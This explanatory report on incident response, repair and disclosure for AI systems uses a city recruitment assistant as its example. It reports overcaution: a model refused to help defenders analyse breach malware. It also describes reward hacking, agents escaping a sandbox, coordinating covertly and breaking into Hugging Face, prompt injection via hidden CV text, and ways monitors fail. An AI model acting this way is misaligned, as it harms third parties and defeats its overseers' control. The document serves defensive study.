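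US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An event that violates or threatens to violate a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy also qualifies. The agencies distinguish control incidents by their source and cybersecurity incidents by their target, so an agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that moves machinery or makes a payment without permission may cause only a control incident.

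The two definitions overlap more than they appear to, because the statute doesn't require an attacker. An agent that breaks its operator's security policy arguably meets the legal definition even if it damages nothing. The new category is therefore useful mainly for directing investigators to the agent. The definitions might apply to the city's assistant as follows:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
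|---|---|---|
| It gives a candidate 97 points because of a line hidden in her CV | No, an attacker instructed it | Yes, the ranking lost its integrity |
| It cancels other people's meetings, unprompted, to free interview slots | Yes, if significant | Arguably, it changed the calendar without authority |
| It enters a university's server, unprompted, to check a degree | Yes | Yes, at the university |
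| It pays an agency to find more candidates without asking | Yes, if significant | Probably not, unless this breaks a security policy |
| It marks down people who took time off to care for children | Probably not, it stayed within its task | No |

The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because someone directed the agent to take them. The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident require different investigations. If a hidden line in a CV made the assistant cancel the meetings, the city needs to find that CV and whoever sent it. If the assistant canceled them unprompted, there is no intruder to find, and every other agent built on the same model may do the same thing.

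Applying the exclusion during an emergency is difficult. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article argues that investigators usually don't know at first why an agent acted, but they do know which account it used, what permissions it had and what it did. The city should therefore cut off the account first and classify the event later.

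### How an agent learns to break rules

Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment is proportional to *R* − *b*, where *R* is the attempt's score and *b* is the average score.

Suppose an agent attempts a nearly impossible task 100 times. It solves the task honestly twice, tricks the scoring program eight times and fails 90 times. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.1, and training reinforces each pass by the difference, 0.9. The total reinforcement is 7.2 for tricking the scorer and 1.8 for honest work, so training favours cheating even though nobody intended it to.

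This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and evaluation. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that every leading model in recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating on a test is usually harmless, but it becomes a security problem when the agent is skilled at hacking and the easiest way to pass is to break into someone else's computer.

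### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

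According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing machines, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or software packages.

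OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments posted while it was active. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. Because the agencies refer to "one or more" agents, the group's actions still count as uninstructed even when one agent took an assignment from another, since that instruction did not come from its operator or an attacker.

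Early reports said that the agents were trying to get the test's answer key. Two staff members of the research organisation METR investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The investigation is valuable because most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the event.

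Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the intrusion, did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

The missing safeguards were isolation and escalation. The sandbox was not fully cut off from the network because the agents needed to install software. OpenAI's staff had noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages, and OpenAI had disallowed it. But Engadget reports that when the shared service failed in early July, the managers who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board. In many conventional breaches, too, someone sees a warning that never reaches the person who could act on it.

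### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had entered three real organisations' systems during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The basic safeguard of separating practice targets from real ones failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations.

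The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) discusses access to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Probing a site may only mean sending it requests, so these events may be less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. The usual control against both probing and entry is a network allowlist, which lets a machine contact only approved addresses.

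Such events are rare in testing. Lebanon24 reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. The figure includes only incidents the laboratory noticed, and it can't be used to predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use, where tasks, permissions and safeguards differ.

### The agent as an insider

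Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) compares a capable agent to "an insider with a very fast clock". Security teams already have methods for dealing with insider threats. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports that CISA's revised insider threat guide now covers AI manipulation and machine identities.

The principle of least privilege applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The city wouldn't give a new personnel officer the payroll password, and the recruitment assistant doesn't need it either. The assistant may need to see when interviewers are free, but it doesn't need to be able to cancel their meetings. A limit on permissions works whether an attacker, a bad reward or a simple mistake caused the action.

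The practice of using separate identities also applies to agents, though organisations often neglect it for software. If the assistant works through a personnel officer's login, the calendar's log will show that the officer cancelled the meetings. TechInformed describes government recommendations that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys, keep a registry of approved agents and their roles, and refuse access to unregistered agents. The city could then cut off the assistant without locking out the officer. But TechInformed warns that misuse may still take longer to detect, because an action under an agent's trusted identity may look legitimate in the logs.

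Operators can monitor agents more easily than people, because they can log every command without intruding on anyone's private life. But there can be too many commands for a person to review. In BeyondTrust research cited by Lebanon24, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands in four weeks. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 127 hours a day. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University quoted by IT Brew, suggests having language models read the logs continuously, though operators would then have to trust another model to notice problems.

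The threat of punishment mostly fails to deter AI agents because, unlike a clerk tempted to steal, they have no salary or freedom to lose. Justin Cappos of New York University told Gold that models consider the consequences of their actions only if developers train them to. Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, before the agent is deployed, but this works only to the extent that what the agent learns carries over to new situations.

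Vetting is still useful for AI agents, but it works differently than it does for employees. An employer can check a candidate's references but can't put the candidate through ten thousand staged temptations, as a developer can with a model. But the developer may replace the model next month, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. A model that behaves well in tests may also stop doing so when its tools and tasks change.

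Insider programmes are also designed for people, who are in one place at a time and need sleep. An agent can run as hundreds of copies, and a NIST workshop covered by ExecutiveGov found that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Using copies of one model as both approvers also weakens the rule that two people must approve a payment. If two officers would each wrongly approve 1% of payments and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve the same payment about once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of one model, given the same documents, are likely to make the same mistakes, so both could wrongly approve close to one payment in 100. The city needs a human or a very different system as the second approver.

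### Five phases of incident management

The October practices follow the usual phases of incident response: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but say deployers may also find them useful. Allied guidance on adopting agents, which CISA (2026) announced in May, fits the city's situation more closely.

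Much of the preparation is standard security practice, including least privilege, network allowlists, drills and single-use machines. The agencies also want operators to write the task's limits into the agent's instructions, restrict communication between agents, and assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should pay special attention to any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a run begins. OpenAI might have prevented the events of July if it had treated messages between agents as a serious breach in May.

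The agencies recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and output, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Operators can also plant canaries, which are decoys outside an agent's permitted area that raise an alarm if the agent touches them. A language model that monitors an agent by reading its output is also vulnerable to prompt injection, so the agencies advise treating that output as a possible attack on the monitor.

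When an agent exceeds its authority, software should automatically stop the run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent reached. The National Law Review notes that investigators should keep the model's weights, logs and records of blocked actions, although doing so may conflict with an organisation's duties to delete personal data. Humans should verify the key facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the agent's. Investigators also need to choose that model in advance. Express Computer reports that a leading American model refused to analyse the malicious material from the Hugging Face break-in because it couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead.

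Recovery means rebuilding from verified copies and checking every layer of containment before restarting. Operators can replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, a careless correction can make the problem worse. Suppose a monitor catches six of the eight cheating attempts in the earlier example, and the developer penalises those six. The other two still earn their reward, so training favours cheating that the monitor misses. The agencies therefore call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

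Reporting starts with the organisations that an agent has harmed, including any it passed through. Legal duties to the authorities, voluntary sharing of lessons and public disclosure come after that. Parnes argues that reporting practices leave victims dangerously exposed, and the practices are voluntary. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI took eight days to detect the intrusion at Hugging Face, then told the company within about a day, so a deadline that runs from detection would not have helped Hugging Face much.

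Under the practices, an event has to be "significant" to count as a control incident, and some of the measures depend on its severity, but the agencies list severity scores as future work. Until they develop a scale, two companies could count the same behaviour differently, and their incident totals will be hard to compare.

### Misconfigured tests or a new threat

Many security professionals think the 2026 cases have little to do with AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the break-in a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI put agents trained to exploit software into separate compartments but gave them all access to a shared service with a network connection. Browser makers learned decades ago to assume that a sandbox will eventually fail and to limit the damage when it does. Shea-Blymyer told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with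 its tests, and Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said such a test should be run on machines with no internet connection.

The record supports much of this. The best-documented cases come from tests, Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, and OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. OpenAI also states that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible, so the July events are not a reliable guide to what a customer's agent will do.

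Misconfiguration is a better explanation for how far the agents got than for why they looked for weaknesses. A weakness does no harm until it is exploited, and ordinary software under test doesn't look for weaknesses to exploit. Not every weakness was an oversight, either. Jessica Ji of Georgetown told Gold that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about the flaw that let the agents out. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, the agents found another way to communicate within days. Fixing every known misconfiguration would not have been enough to contain them.

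Horatau's remedy also requires a change in the threat model. To build a sandbox for hostile code, a team has to treat the agent as hostile, even though the team's own company made it and nobody has tampered with it. After that, textbooks already cover most of what the team needs. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) took a similar position a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, regarding traditional safeguards as essential but possibly insufficient. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) identifies one likely gap in existing incident-response frameworks, which do not deal adequately with a system whose reasons for acting nobody can observe.

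The city should start with the familiar controls. Its assistant is much less dangerous than a research model trained to hack. Giving it a separate account and narrow calendar rights, and having a person send the invitations, would prevent most of the harm it could do by exceeding its authority. A laboratory testing the most capable models has a harder problem, because the agent may be better than the laboratory's engineers at finding flaws in its security.

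## Testing, repair and disclosure when flaws cannot be patched

After an investigator traces an incident to an AI model, someone has to repair the model, check the repair and warn other users. Conventional cybersecurity has a routine like this for ordinary software, but it assumes that a flaw is in a particular place.

### Bugs and tendencies

Suppose the parser in the city's old recruitment system read "2015–present" as one year of experience. A programmer could fix the error by correcting the line that handles date ranges. AI is reducing the work such repairs take. At a forum in July, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program (2026), which assigns reference numbers to publicly known software flaws, that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human, although people still reviewed them.

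Now suppose the language model that replaced the parser underrates people who write in a second language. The supplier takes 1,000 CVs, makes a copy of each with the same facts in less fluent English, and finds that the model scores the copy lower in 300 cases. The tendency comes from many weights, which also help the model read job titles and compare careers. The supplier can train the model further on corrected examples and repeat the test. If the count falls to 40, the flaw is smaller but remains. The extra training may also have changed the scores of other applicants whom the test didn't cover.

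For some software, programmers can go beyond testing and prove that the code matches its specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes such a formal proof for the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof just to check the individual machine instructions. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first write down formally how a program should behave. Cryptographers can do that for encryption, but nobody has done it for choosing a planning officer, so there is no specification to check the recruitment model against.

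Owners of ordinary software don't repair everything either. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* quotes a speaker at the Black Hat security conference who wants security leaders to convince their superiors that never patching some flaws is an option. But those owners are deciding whether to spend time on a complete fix they can usually get, while the owner of a flawed model may not have one.

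### Adversarial examples and the defences against them

Researchers have studied this problem longest in adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. For an image classifier *f* and an image *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that alters no pixel value by more than a small limit *ε* but makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Tiny changes to an image can be enough because their effects add up. In a simplified classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the attacker can move every value by *ε* in whichever direction raises the score. The total gain is *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes. A small colour image has about 150,000 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, the average weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by 0.01, the score moves by 15, though a person would probably notice nothing. Real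 classifiers are more complicated, but over such short distances many behave enough like a weighted sum for the method to work. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the best direction, while one who doesn't can estimate it from the model's answers, or build the example on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

A word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel can, so attackers swap words, add typing errors or append odd strings. An applicant might discover that "spearheaded" earns four more points than "led". The resulting CV would contain no hidden instruction and no lie, so the city would have trouble saying whether the change was an attack.

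The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such inputs during training and teaches the model the right answers. It helps mainly against the kinds of change the developer thought of, and it often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Many other defences have failed under closer testing. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and got past six completely and one partially. Those seven had mostly made it harder for an attacking program to calculate how to change an input to cause an error, while leaving the model's errors in place. Carlini and other researchers later broke most of the 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

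This research may make the practical danger look larger than it is. Musser, Spring and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that the field concentrates on adversarial examples and often assumes an attacker who can set individual pixels, which few real attackers can do. They also consider it unclear how far a general-purpose defence against several types of attack is possible.

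### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Musser and colleagues reported on a July 2022 workshop where security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials discussed whether existing processes could handle flaws in AI. They identified several ways these flaws differ from those in ordinary software. A flaw usually arises from how the training data and training algorithm interact, so developers can rarely predict it before training the model. Repairing it may require retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal tasks, and may not fix the flaw.

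Retraining can also make flaws disappear and return. If a supplier retrains the recruitment model every week on new applications, the advantage of writing "spearheaded" may vanish in March and return in May without anyone working on it. A weakness in the supplier's main model may be missing from the copy the city has tuned on its own records, and a fix for one may not work on the other.

People may not agree that a flaw exists. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make facial recognition less reliable. The wearer may be trying to evade a camera or may just be shielding their eyes from the sun.

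The workshop participants expected operators to leave systems with known flaws running more often than they would with ordinary software, and to focus on reducing the harm. But they did not think the differences justified separate processes for AI. They recommended extending the existing ones with help from people who study bias in algorithms, because that group already had experience with failures caused by poor data and design choices. The workshop took place before most organisations had used a chatbot, but the participants' point about retraining applies just as much to large language models.

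### How much a clean test shows

Nobody can confirm that a flaw is gone by reading the weights, so the supplier has to rely on repeated trials. If attack attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 100.

The same formula shows how much can be concluded from a test in which no attack succeeds. If the true attack success rate were 1%, a tester would see no successes in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on 300 tests therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. In general the bound is about 3/*n*, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes around 3,000 tests, and 0.01% takes 30,000. A supplier could truthfully report a perfect score on 300 tests for an assistant that a persistent attacker would probably defeat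 within 100 tries.

Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble the attacks to come. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible wordings always fool the assistant and the others never do. Someone who picks wordings at random succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker who sees that notes addressed to a filing clerk raise the score slightly will try more notes of that kind, and may find one that works within ten attempts. These attempts are not independent, because the attacker uses what each one reveals to choose the next. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, they can use it every time and sell it to other applicants. If the tester's 300 wordings included no notes to clerks, the tester would have seen no sign of this weakness.

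Dependence between attempts can also make repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a 0.2% chance of a successful injection in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 3.0%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, so attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. A buyer can't reliably calculate long-run risk from a single-attempt rate, because the formula can overestimate or underestimate it.

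Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) has long called penetration testing a "badness-ometer" because it can prove that a system is insecure but provides little evidence that one is secure. In announcing its paper *No Security Meter for AI*, BIML (2026) said that AI benchmarks are worse, partly because publishing them contaminates them. It cited UC Berkeley research in which an agent received near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing any tasks. BIML recommends using benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks, never to rate their security.

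### The proof that NIST announced

NIST's case for continuous monitoring rests partly on a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy that blocks some prompts. A checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem:

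1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Choose a number *n*, and for each forbidden prompt *x* consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
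3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*. When *n* is large, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the search program ever produced an *x*, the statement about that *x* would be false, yet the checker accepts only true statements. So the checker never accepts one, and infinitely many truths about forbidden prompts are beyond its reach.

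Vassilev concludes that whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. NIST announced the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

The five steps are not enough to establish this conclusion. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how short a program can be and still output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The prompts in the argument also come from the set that the policy already blocks. Finally, a finite guardrail that refuses every prompt is perfectly robust, though useless, so the theorem has to include some requirement that the system still answers legitimate requests.

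Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle, but he argues that nobody could ever compile it. He is right, and this doesn't depend on Gödel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

Two preprints from November 2026 state the missing requirement, though for programs that an agent tries to run rather than for prompts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no guardrail can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour while letting every other program through. A designer can still block every program with that behaviour by accepting that the guardrail will sometimes stop harmless ones.

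*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for centuries. A gatekeeper who watches the program can confirm a violation if the safe opens, but cannot prove by watching that it never will. A time limit makes the question answerable, but some programs must then be run for almost all of the allotted time.

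Pérez-Acle also notes that the theorem concerns the worst case. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggested that the trouble comes from adversarial programs and seldom from typical ones. A gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The city could apply this very old security technique by letting its assistant call only three approved calendar functions and never run code of its own.

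None of these theorems shows that continuous updating works. If every finite set of guardrails has a gap, the updated set has one too. The argument for updating is economic. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and he hopes that constant hardening will make the search cost more than they can afford. Whether it does depends on how fast defenders close gaps compared with how fast AI lowers the cost of looking for them, and no theorem can settle that. Adaptive attackers' record of breaking defences is better evidence for NIST's advice than the proof is.

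### Running a system with known flaws

NIST's announcement recommends three activities in place of finding and patching flaws: using red teams to look for new attacks before criminals do, continuously updating guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. For the city, most of this work would be on the systems around the model.

The city would begin by testing at every change. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, as saying that a model update, a new prompt or a reconfigured agent should automatically trigger a set of attack tests. Software companies already rerun their tests whenever a programmer changes the code. The city would have to rerun its tests even when its own staff have changed nothing, because the supplier may have updated the model.

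Between updates, the city needs to notice when the model's behaviour shifts. It could keep 200 reference CVs for which personnel officers have agreed an acceptable range of scores, and run them through the assistant every week. A three-point change in one CV's score may be random, but if 150 scores move in the same direction, something has changed. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop doubted that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and logins would catch such a change or a prompt injection. Its article *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists further obstacles, including logs scattered across different systems, gradual declines in performance that are hard to detect, and a lack of accepted standards for monitoring tools.

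When the city learns of a new attack, the quickest response is a filter, which the supplier can install in hours, while retraining takes much longer. But filters make mistakes. Suppose 10 of the year's 5,000 CVs contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will flag 109 CVs, 100 of them honest. If the city rejects flagged applicants automatically, it does more harm than the attack did. If a personnel officer reads the flagged CVs instead, the officer will have about two extra CVs to read each week.

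Rollback means returning to an earlier version that behaved acceptably. The city can do this only if someone has kept the old weights, instructions and filter settings, because the system's behaviour depends on all three. The old version still has its own flaws, some of which attackers may already know. Rollback also affects only future decisions. If the city discovers in June that the April update overrated certain applicants, it has to rescore everyone assessed since the update, which it can do only if it kept their CVs, and it may already have hired someone based on the faulty scores.

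The most dependable protection is to limit the consequences of an error. The city already has a person send the invitations. It could also hold rejection letters for a week so that staff can correct a bad batch of scores before the letters go out.

### What a report on a model flaw must contain

Outsiders find many flaws. In conventional cybersecurity they usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and publish later. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) proposed a version for machine learning called coordinated flaw disclosure. They argued that a problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, and that bias and untrustworthy behaviour matter even when they don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability.

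One set of steps that crashes a program is enough evidence of a software bug, but evidence of a flaw in a model has to show how often the flaw occurs. A screenshot of a bad answer shows only that it happened once, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. A researcher who suspects that a certain sentence raises applicants' scores should add it to, say, 50 CVs, add a neutral sentence of the same length to copies of the same CVs, and report how many scores rose in each set. The supplier can then repeat the experiment and later check whether a repair has lowered the rate.

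The report also has to identify the system precisely. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that developers told them they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person used it and the person's location, because location can determine which law applies. The channel matters because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, each with its own filters. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

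Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms help the recipient sort reports but discourage people from filing them. Recipients seldom pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. Only one of the 12 gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for a researcher to keep or send, even as evidence.

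Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a reporting system that accepts any kind of flaw. They took advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would be among the recipients of its reports. The form has six required fields and asks for more information only when earlier answers make it relevant. The system can send one standard report to several developers and databases.

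### Whether a model flaw should have a CVE number

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number gives everyone the same name for a flaw, so customers can look up whether their software has it. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum stressed that the number doesn't indicate how urgent the flaw is.

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should go to flaws in applications and software frameworks, and generally not to flaws in models. On this view, insecure code around a model should get a number, while tampered weights and poisoned datasets should be recorded in systems for tracking supply chains. NVIDIA treats a model's tendency to memorise data or yield to adversarial inputs as a statistical property that application designers have to allow for. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it benefits from a rule under which their weaknesses don't count as vulnerabilities. But the working group behind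 a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers reached a similar view. According to CVE Board minutes, it found that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

EchoLeak fits this division well. It received a CVE number because Microsoft could repair the product, even though the underlying model remained open to injected instructions. The recruitment model's bias against second-language writers fits badly because there is no version that fixes it and no complete repair. If it is left off the CVE list, however, it will be missed by the many organisations that find their weaknesses by matching an inventory against that list. A separate record of the model version, the test and the measured rate would suit such flaws better than a number that implies a patch.

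Companies' policies are more generous than one might expect from NVIDIA's argument. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure and bug bounty rules, found that data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks were eligible more than 80% of the time. Vendors treated flaws in AI features less consistently. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme.

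### Legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher who tests someone else's model takes a legal risk. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and people have argued for years over whether it covers good-faith security research. Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI need no unauthorised access, since the attacker uses the same form or chat window as everyone else. But the law also prohibits unauthorised damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data, and a test CV that distorts a real ranking of applicants might count as damage. In 2023, Musser and colleagues advised against a new law on "AI hacking", because a broad one could also put good-faith researchers at legal risk.

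A company can remove part of the risk with a disclosure programme that authorises outsiders to test its product. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other researchers urged AI companies to adopt broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow the agreed rules. To protect someone studying jailbreaks, the promise needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because the tests may break the terms of use and can look like misuse.

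A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a tester makes the city's assistant reveal a real applicant's medical history, the applicant and the data protection authority may still take action against the tester. Researchers can reduce this risk by using invented CVs and stopping once they have shown a leak is possible. Those who still fear retaliation may prefer to report anonymously, but that option is available for only 3 of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey.

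### Sharing warnings about attacks on AI

Security teams warn one another partly by sharing indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an attack, such as the checksum of a malicious file or the network address it contacts. Other organisations load these indicators into their monitoring tools and search for matches.

Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, looked for equivalents for AI. Their worked examples are still familiar: checksums of malicious model files on Hugging Face and the addresses associated with them. These help against known files, but an attacker can evade a checksum by changing the last decimal place of one weight, without changing the model's behaviour.

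Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. If two 64-bit codes differ in only three bits, one file is probably a modified copy of the other. This could help the city find a disguised version of a known malicious model, but it would also match harmless models, because thousands of developers tune the same popular open models. A close match shows common ancestry but does not prove sabotage. They leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators for future work.

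If organisations exchange the exact text of hidden instructions, they will catch only attackers who reuse templates. Collections of known attacks also vary in quality. One that Krawczyk and colleagues review has about 602,000 samples but no labels showing which ones are attacks.

Public databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities do not measure how often attacks happen. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database covered 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. The AI Vulnerability Database listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, none of them from 2024. Musser and colleagues observed that the incident database depends on public reports and mostly contains failures and misuse, while companies that detect an attack on their own systems rarely disclose it.

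At the 2022 workshop, participants from industry and government wanted a trusted place to exchange such information in confidence. Participants at NIST's 2026 workshop were still asking for coordinated ways to share it and common formats for reports. According to the National Law Review, the federal practices for control incidents advise organisations that train or test agents to set up channels through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. These channels help victims who know whose agent was involved. Hugging Face didn't know when it reported its intrusion in July, and victims in that position also need a coordinating body that can warn every likely source.

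## Extending cybersecurity risk management to AI

When a city hears of a new attack on AI systems, it has to decide whether the attack threatens its own recruitment assistant and how much to spend on stopping it. Organisations make these decisions through risk management, a cycle of identifying risks, assessing how likely and harmful each one is, choosing a treatment, and monitoring the result against the level of risk they have agreed to tolerate. They record the answers in a risk register, a table with one entry for each risk. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released in October, explains how registers for separate systems feed into a risk profile of the whole organisation, which helps senior leaders oversee risks and allocate money.

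This cycle can also be applied to AI systems, but much of the information each step needs is missing or soon out of date.

### Listing what to protect

A conventional inventory of the recruitment system would list the server, database, software licences and staff accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on its May workshop also calls for detailed records of models, data sources, agents, the identities they use and the outside suppliers they depend on. The city would also have to record its instructions and filter settings alongside its models, datasets and add-ons, because changing any of these can change the rankings. The supplier can also replace the model on its own servers, making the city's inventory wrong without any change the city can see.

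Many organisations lack a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In a 2025 World Economic Forum report cited by Gekker and colleagues, only 37% of organisations had one, although 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year.

Even a complete inventory of the city's own assets can leave out something as important as an applicant's chance of a fair assessment. That chance belongs to the applicant, so the inventory includes it only if the city chooses to add it.

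### Estimating likelihood without a record

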